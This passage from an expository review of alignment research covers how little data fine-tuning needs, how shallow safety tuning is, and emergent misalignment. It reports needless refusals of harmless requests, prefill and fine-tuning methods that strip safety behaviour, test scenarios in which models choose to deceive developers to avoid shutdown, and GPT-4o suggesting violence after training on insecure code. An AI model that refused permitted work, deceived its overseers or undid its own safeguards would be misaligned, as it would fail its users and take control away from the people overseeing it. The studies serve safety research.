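Here η is the learning rate, L is the length of the feature's vector, and q is the share of fine-tuning examples that contain the feature. The last term is the gap between how often each answer is right in those examples (t) and the probability the model gives it (p). The effect of a common feature with a long vector on the answer can therefore change within a few steps. If q is zero, the effect stays the same, as in the earlier linear models. Training on the original answers again reverses the sign of the gap and pushes the scores back.

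Retraining the last layer on balanced sets of Waterbirds photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1%. Each set contained at most 532 photographs, because the smallest held-out group has 133. In the story models, 30 steps of training brought back much of a behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. Further training might reverse safety tuning in the same way, which would be worrying.

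A small dataset is much less useful when the model lacks a suitable feature. For MNLI, a new last layer on the pretrained BERT-Base did little better than chance, even though the balanced sets used to train it could contain almost 3,700 sentence pairs. A new last layer reached 73.8% only after the whole model had trained on about 206,000 pairs, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those were needed. In the idealised networks of *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, the number of examples needed to learn one missing feature grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

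## Does alignment tuning on a thousand examples change more than style?

If a pretrained language model already has most of the features it needs, a small dataset might be enough to turn it into a chat assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a small dataset is enough. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment tuning only teaches it which format to use when answering people. "Alignment" here covers any training that makes a model a useful assistant, not just safety training.

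### One thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues put together 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from 2023, and called the result LIMA.

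With more passes over the 1,000 examples, the model got worse at predicting new Stack Exchange answers, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the answers it wrote got better. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. All these models are long obsolete, so the result is useful for judging the hypothesis but not as a guide to current systems.

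The 52,000 examples differed from LIMA's in quality as well as number. Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a smaller LLaMA model. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers, but filtering out poor examples raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in six of ten test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. They argue that the model must have learned to converse in pretraining, because 30 dialogues are too few to teach it.

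In all these tests, a person or another model judged how good the answers were, and style can affect that judgement. The tests are therefore weak evidence about abilities such as mathematics, where a well-written answer can be wrong.

### Alignment by prompt alone

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined where a tuned model departs from its pretrained version. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the text so far to the pretrained Llama-2-7b and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. It ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The other tokens were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models usually agreed on the words that carried facts.

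This method understates how much the models differ, because the pretrained model always continues text the chat model has begun. Once an answer starts with "I cannot", almost any language model will predict a refusal, so one changed token can determine whether the model refuses, even if both versions predict the same tokens after it. When the pretrained Llama-2-7b wrote its own answers, it scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety, compared with 5.00 for the chat model.

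Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, before each question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

| Pretrained model | With a plain prompt | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
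| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so these models must already have been able to write such answers. Lin and colleagues note that coding, mathematics and tasks where a model acts as an agent may still need fine-tuning.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison with more models on a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, URIAL matched the official tuned versions only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn, it did significantly worse than tuning, possibly because its three examples contain no follow-up questions.

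Tuning can also affect more than style. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the pretrained Mistral 7B answered correctly when prompted with URIAL, while the official tuned version answered that the name had not changed. This is only one example, but a change of style alone would not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Tasks where more data keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks that a computer can score. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 100 to 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset contained. Accuracy rose with the number of examples D on every task, and roughly followed a power law:

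accuracy ≈ a × D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66, so the curve gives an accuracy of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Extra data helps less when b is larger. The last column below, calculated from b, gives the relative gain in score from ten times as much data. For example, a gain of 35% would raise a score of 40% to 54%.

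| Task for Llama 3 8B | Examples available | b | Gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 7,500 | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that need two facts | 2,700 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Following instructions (Conifer data) | 5,000 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following instructions (Dolly data) | 15,000 | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 23.43 | 10% |

The power law describes only the range the researchers tested, since the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. They also trained every model for three passes, so larger datasets came with more weight updates. Their settings give 150 updates for 100 maths examples and about 1,400 for 7,500, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

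Raghavendra and colleagues also compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 maths examples. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems after the LIMA training and 46.5% after the maths training. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the maths-trained model's on only 0.24%. GPT-4o apparently used style as a shortcut for quality, which casts doubt on preference ratings as evidence for the hypothesis. On the questions that need two facts, however, it favoured the more accurate model.

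To find out what the extra examples taught, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Total mistakes closely followed reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 for maths), which the researchers take as evidence that better reasoning caused the improvement. This correlation is weak evidence, because almost any wrong answer to a maths problem contains a reasoning error. The early plateau in formatting errors is better evidence that the later gains came from something other than format. Even so, the models could have been learning to apply reasoning skills they already had.

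### Learning new facts

A stricter test is whether fine-tuning can teach a model something it could not have learned in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the pretrained model and a version they had first fine-tuned on other two-step questions.

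| Model | Question | Before seeing the events | After fine-tuning on them | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Pretrained | Two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Tuned on two-step questions | Direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Tuned on two-step questions | Two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly added some knowledge, although the scores on the direct questions mostly measure memorisation because those questions were also the training examples. The added knowledge contradicts a strict version of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining, but not Zhou and colleagues' claim that almost all of it does.

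Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning helps a model learn new facts, but the tuned model already outperformed the pretrained one before either was trained on those facts. Fine-tuning on the events then improved both models by similar amounts, 25 and 28 points on the two-step questions. The benefit of reasoning training is clearer when the event is in the prompt, where the tuned model gained 44 points and the pretrained one 22. Training on two-step questions seems to have improved the model's use of information in the prompt more than its ability to learn new facts.

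### One thousand examples or twenty thousand

A much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), found that models fine-tuned on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than models fine-tuned on 1,000. This comparison used only three of the study's ten pretrained models. In total, the study compared 757 fine-tuned models, made from pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten datasets covering general instructions, coding, maths and older language tasks.

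The two studies probably disagree because Raghavendra and colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained for, whereas Harada and colleagues used 12 benchmarks that cover many subjects. Training on 20,000 maths problems could improve a model's maths without improving its coding or general knowledge. Harada and colleagues also trained for up to ten passes instead of three, which may have let the models learn more from 1,000 examples.

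Some of their other results support the hypothesis. The most useful datasets tended to be those that the pretrained model could already predict well, as one would expect if tuning brings out existing abilities. But they did not find the benefit from carefully selecting examples that Zhou and colleagues had found. LIMA's examples brought no large gains over 1,000 examples from two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat.

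The location of the weight changes suggests that tuning affects more than the final wording. The changes were largest in the upper layers, but their size correlated best with improved performance about 60% of the way through the network, though this is only a correlation. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) ran a more direct test by changing only the last linear layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token. This reproduced the effects of alignment on safety and toxic language, but only part of its effect on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

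### The hypothesis in bits

These studies are hard to compare because they use different criteria for calling alignment superficial, such as few examples, few changed tokens or a change in one layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these criteria with a single measure, the amount of information needed to adapt a model to a task.

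They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. For school maths, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

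A program that solved 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it had a language model to call on. The conditional complexity counts only the length of the program and treats the model's weights, θ, as free:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

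The difference between the two, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than defining "short".

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best. Each program's length is an upper limit on the true complexity. They built the programs using three methods, which correspond to the earlier arguments for the hypothesis.

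| Method | What the program stores | What it does before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions and a few examples | Puts them in front of each question |
| Training on a subset | Some of the training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them |
| Adapter | The added weights from LoRA | Attaches them to the model |

For the first two methods, the language model compresses the stored text. As in minimum description length, examples to which the model already assigns high probability take up little space. Adapter weights mostly take 16 bits each. The smallest LoRA adapter for one layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 8,192 weights, or about 16 kilobytes (KB). The length also includes the program's code, but not standard software libraries.

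### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, all open models from 2025. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K math problems. Adapting Olmo 3 32B with a 545-byte program raised its score to 72.2%, and a 151 KB program raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. For comparison, that model's pretraining data took up about 24 terabytes.

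Code makes up most of the two shortest programs, so the task-specific information takes up even fewer bytes. A few dozen bytes cannot teach a model arithmetic. The pretrained Olmo 3 32B could evidently already solve most of the problems, but did not when given only the question.

Prompting usually gave the best results for the shortest programs, training on a subset for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore see the earlier arguments for the hypothesis as different ways of finding short programs.

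Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reached 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters. Training on worked examples required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their results to answer two criticisms of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that a few examples do not bring a model to its best score. Task complexity allows for this because it depends on the target score. For Olmo 3 32B, a 151 KB program scored 78.4% on GSM8K, but even much longer programs did not substantially improve on that, so a higher score may take far more information. The other criticism rests on the finding that changing only the last layer gives poor results in maths.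 On GSM8K, that method produced a program that was neither short nor accurate, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it out.

The first answer makes the hypothesis easier to defend but weaker. Zhou and colleagues predicted that a small dataset would be enough to tune a model well, and the power laws are evidence against that for maths. The newer version requires only that a model can reach high scores with little fine-tuning, and doesn't specify how high the scores must be or how little fine-tuning must be enough.

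### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the whole series of fine-tuning stages that turns a pretrained model into a finished product.

| Model and task | Best score when pretrained | Program size needed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, maths | 58.4% | About 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, maths | 67.6% | About 625 KB |
| Olmo 3 7B, instructions with checkable rules | 68.5% | About 3.1 megabytes |

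After post-training, the models could reach higher scores, such as 82.8% on maths for SmolLM3, and lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 KB made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training lets a short program reach it.

The 6.2 gigabyte figure probably overstates what SmolLM3 needs. It is about the size of the entire model, which suggests that the program stored every fine-tuned weight. The maths training data reportedly take up only about 4 megabytes. A program that stored those data and repeated the same training should, in principle, produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

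The comparison also does not show what a thousand examples can do, because post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3 and 180 for the Olmo 3 models. That text included training data for both the maths and the instruction tests. Seeing those data earlier could explain part of the effect, so the researchers checked this with two further tasks. By the paper's definitions, the two versions of each model are also separated by an intermediate stage of training, which covered 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3.

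### Small updates, large changes

A short program can change behaviour a lot. In the earlier grid of Spanish and code, two bits are enough to pick out one of the four rules, yet the language rule and the code rule give opposite answers on every test passage.

The number of bits needed to specify a rule depends on how likely the rule was before fine-tuning. If the pretrained prior gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000, specifying it takes log₂ 22,000, or about 14 bits, which is less than two bytes. A list of 10,000 random ten-digit phone numbers takes about 40 KB, but a model could memorise it without changing its answer to any other question.

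Fine-tuning experiments also show that a small change can have a broad effect on a model's behaviour. Training on 405 extra sentence pairs corrected all of BERT's errors on swapped subjects and objects. Under the wrapper account, a change as simple as adding one to an old count can alter every answer. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

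A model can also lose an ability while keeping the information needed for it. *Represented but misread* (2026) links post-training to a decline in language models' ability to recognise their own writing. The models still represented the relevant information when they read the text, but in some of them, including Gemma 3, less of it was available when they answered. The paper concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how these models represent text, but not for the models as a whole.

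We also can't tell from task complexity which feature a model uses to reach its score. On the Waterbirds training set, a program that used only the background would be 95% accurate. If that program were shorter than one that recognised birds, its length would be the task's complexity at 95% accuracy. A low complexity would then show that the background shortcut was easy to reach, not that the model had learned about birds in pretraining.

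Researchers could test this by measuring complexity twice, once on ordinary data and once on a challenge set. The difference would be the extra information needed to make the model use the target feature. The method resembles Lovering and colleagues' comparison of how easily a model learns each feature, but it would apply to a whole task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only overall scores on standard tests.

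The 13 safety examples among LIMA's 1,000 training examples may have taught the model to look for openly harmful wording instead of harm itself. Each paired a harmful or toxic prompt with a partial or full refusal. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the harmful intent was implicit. For example, when a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug. Thirty prompts are too few to be sure, and Zhou and colleagues did not test which features LIMA used.

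## How durable is safety behaviour learned from little data?

Researchers often call safety tuning like LIMA's shallow, but they use the word for three different problems. The tuning may change only the first words of a reply, leaving little to stop the model from continuing a harmful reply once it has started. It may teach the model to respond to surface cues in a request, such as the word "kill", instead of to actual harm. Or further training may easily undo it. A model can have one of these problems without the others. For example, it could respond correctly to actual harm and still lose its safety behaviour after a little more training.

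### What a few hundred safety examples achieve

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the amount of safety data by fine-tuning LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response generated by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The model's general abilities did not suffer noticeably, even with 2,000.

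The phrasing of the examples mattered too. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their harmful questions as instructions with the same content. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions.

In later studies, reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, needed even less data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), 10 examples made three such models nearly as safe as 1,000 did, or safer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used 700 selected examples to match the safety achieved by training on a 40,000-example dataset. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis.

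### Needless refusals

More safety data also made Bianchi and colleagues' models refuse harmless requests. They tested this with 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training on 2,000 safety examples, the LLaMA model treated more than half of them as dangerous.

A likely reason is that the safety data were ambiguous. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) points out that they contained no harmless requests that looked harmful. A model could fit them equally well by refusing harmful requests or by refusing requests with alarming words, however many such examples it saw. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the data, which rose from 0.5% to 9%.

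Models also learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording around the harmful part of a request, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), so the shortcut need not involve alarming words. Too much safety data is also not the only cause of needless refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found them early in the fine-tuning of a small Qwen model. The model barely distinguished harmful prompts from prompts that only seemed harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed this.

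If ambiguity is the problem, counterexamples should help. *STAR-1* (2025) introduced a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), training on this set raised one model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 36.4%. *STAR-1* also tested adding up to 915 harmless requests with the same structure as harmful ones. Across two models, this reduced the average refusal rate on harmless prompts from 31.1% to 21.9%.

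However, surface cues do not fully explain refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately and found that refusals depended more on whether a request was harmful than on how alarming it sounded.

### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety tuning has its effect. They took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and fed each answer, token by token, to a safety-tuned model and its pretrained version. At each position, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

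KL = Σ P_tuned(token) × ln [P_tuned(token) / P_pretrained(token)]

The sum covers every possible next token and is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so safety tuning changed how the models began a reply to a harmful request far more than how they continued one.

This can still make a model look safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If tuning cuts the first probability from 50% to 0.01% and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. The tuned Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

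The opening of a reply also strongly affects what follows. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety tuning can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings more likely.

Ordinary safety data give a model little reason to learn anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow one. The rules "open with a refusal" and "avoid harmful content throughout" therefore fit these data equally well. Qi and colleagues argue that this explains several known weaknesses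 of safety-tuned models, because in each case the reply gets past its opening without a refusal.

### Deeper safety training

To separate the two rules, Qi and colleagues made 256 "recovery" examples, in which a reply begins with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned the already safe Llama 2 7B chat model on these, together with ordinary instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them. The refusal came at the start, as usual, in half of the safety training, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the other half.

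| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that had already begun badly | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% |
| Requests altered to defeat refusals | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
| Changed settings for sampling replies | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

(The last two rows give results for two sets of requests each.)

The divergence from the pretrained model also rose at later positions, so the tuning now affected more of the reply. On a general helpfulness test, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. As with the sentence pairs added to MNLI, a few hundred examples changed behaviour substantially because they covered a case missing from the model's earlier data.

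More recent work has found other ways to extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages on preferences between safe and unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Models may already have the information they need to suppress unsafe text this far into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, even if the model keeps writing it.

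The model trained on recovery examples lost less of its safety behaviour when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it further on harmless tasks, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. In the original chat model, fine-tuning on harmful data changed predictions most for the first few tokens of a response and removed most of the safety behaviour within a few weight updates.

They therefore tried a training objective that protects the opening of a reply. It multiplies the usual update at each token by

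w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the new model's probability for the training token divided by the original safe model's. At the start of training, r is 1, so w is also 1 and the update is normal. If the new model becomes ten times as likely to produce the token, w falls to 0.02 with β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens. For tokens after the fifth, β is 0.1, and w would still be 0.89.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised the Llama model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning with the new objective raised it only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Harmful fine-tuning data raised the rate to between 80% and 91% under ordinary training, but to no more than 11% under the new objective. For these models, then, safety behaviour was easy to undo largely because it depended on so few tokens. The new objective protects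 a model only if whoever controls the training chooses to use it.

### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general reason why further training undoes alignment. The paper calls it elasticity, the tendency of a tuned model to return to the behaviour it had after pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, since text that it predicts well takes few bits to encode. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly. When it has to fit pretraining data, alignment data and some new data together, it does best overall by giving priority to the largest set. Ji and colleagues derive a rule for how much the fit to each older dataset changes when a little new data arrives:

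size of pretraining data × change in fit ≈ size of alignment data × change in fit

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

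The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities all follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. The paper also interprets the increase in the theorem's quantity as worse compression, but it defines that quantity as a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean better compression. The claim that alignment data lose out therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

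Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist alignment by saving three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collecting answers from each. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as a pull back towards pretraining. Some of the differences were tiny, though, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses in each comparison also come from different texts, so the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

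The tests of rebound are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first round began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour.

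Rebound was also stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. In the Qwen family, the initial drop became steeper and the later decline slower as model size increased from 0.5 to 4 to 7 billion parameters. The same happened across TinyLlama checkpoints as pretraining increased from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed rebound, although only on film reviews. The direction of these trends agrees with the theory, but none of the experiments tested whether the shift is inversely proportional to dataset size.

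### Does the volume of data decide?

The theory leaves out two things that matter in real safety tuning. It assumes the model learns all the data together, but developers train in stages, and the latest stage can have a large effect. It also counts every pretraining token equally, although most web text provides little evidence about how an assistant should answer a dangerous request. If behaviour depended only on the total volume of data, Bianchi and colleagues' 500 safety examples could hardly have changed a model pretrained on a vast amount of text.

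Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining's influence directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

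They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios, such as deciding whether to deceive developers to avoid being shut down. They had written synthetic documents about only some of the scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
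| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations (including 150,000 safety examples) and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On the scenarios covered by the documents, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The effect of pretraining lasted through far more safety data than Bianchi and colleagues used.

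The safety examples may have left this prior in place because they mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. The number of relevant examples may matter more than the total, as with the values that reward models inherit from pretraining.

Two other results suggest that durability does not depend simply on the amount of data. Adding 500 million synthetic tokens at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding about eleven times as many throughout, with misaligned choices after post-training at 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was better aligned after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary text, so it did not simply revert to the behaviour described in its pretraining data.

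Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same as after post-training. This was a weak test because the new data did not oppose the safety training and partly repeated earlier material, whereas Ji and colleagues had measured rebound by training on the opposite behaviour. Together, the two studies suggest that safety behaviour does not inevitably wear off with further training, and that the content of the new data matters as well as the amount of old data.

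Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written actions is a limited measure of how a model would behave.

### Narrow data and rebound

The variety of the safety data affects how long the behaviour lasts. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive this from how fine-tuning changes probabilities. Each update makes the training text more likely and the model's current replies less likely. They call the first change's effect on alignment the driving force and the second's the rebound force.

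In the simplest case, replies are one token long and training on one reply does not directly affect others. The rebound force is then

rebound = −a Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ qⱼ²

Here a is the probability of a safe reply, pᵢ is the share of safe replies that use wording i, and qⱼ is the share of unsafe replies that use wording j. Suppose 90% of replies are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten wordings. If every safe reply is identical, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the safe replies are also spread evenly over ten wordings, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose its safety behaviour faster than one that has learned varied refusals.

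Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of responses to the same harmful prompts. The first set used a single refusal sentence, the second used ten, the third contained full responses from another model, and the fourth rewrote those responses in ten styles. Models trained on more varied responses became safer. When the researchers later trained the models on unsafe data, those trained on narrower responses lost their safety faster, even when they had started out equally safe. The same happened when the later training used ordinary instruction data.

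The single-sentence refusals are probably also much shorter than the full responses, so some of the difference may come from the amount of text rather than its variety. This objection applies less to the comparison between the last two sets. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, and their theory covers only short fine-tuning on example responses.

Rebound does not fully erase the earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on safe responses, then on unsafe ones until its safety score had returned to its starting level. The model still gave the safe responses higher probabilities than it had before any safety training. With the longest initial safety training, these were equivalent to about 35% per token, compared with 25% originally. Models given more initial safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster, much as the story models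 in Jain and colleagues' experiments quickly recovered their plot twists. A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain these differences. The effect works in both directions, so a model that developers have corrected may also relearn bad behaviour quickly.

### Making safety behaviour last

Reinforcement learning may produce more durable behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model on a mixture in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as honesty and caution in realistic situations. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. On three broad tests of alignment, scored from 0 to 1, scores fell by an average of 0.10 in the model with the reinforcement learning and 0.36 in the one without it. The difference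 was much smaller on medical tests, which measured the behaviour targeted by the fine-tuning.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the comparison which part of the reinforcement learning helped, since the second model had received none. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make behaviour harder to change. The 5% also increased needless caution slightly. The refusal rate in everyday conversations was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for a model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning without the 5%.

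## How can a small, narrow dataset change behaviour broadly?

Fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model behaves on subjects that never appear in the data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and described in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

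### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code when the request explained that the code was for educational purposes. So flawed code alone cannot explain the effect.

The original data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", because both lead to flawed code in every training example. The educational requests fit the first rule but not the second, because giving people the flawed code they asked for does not work against their interests.

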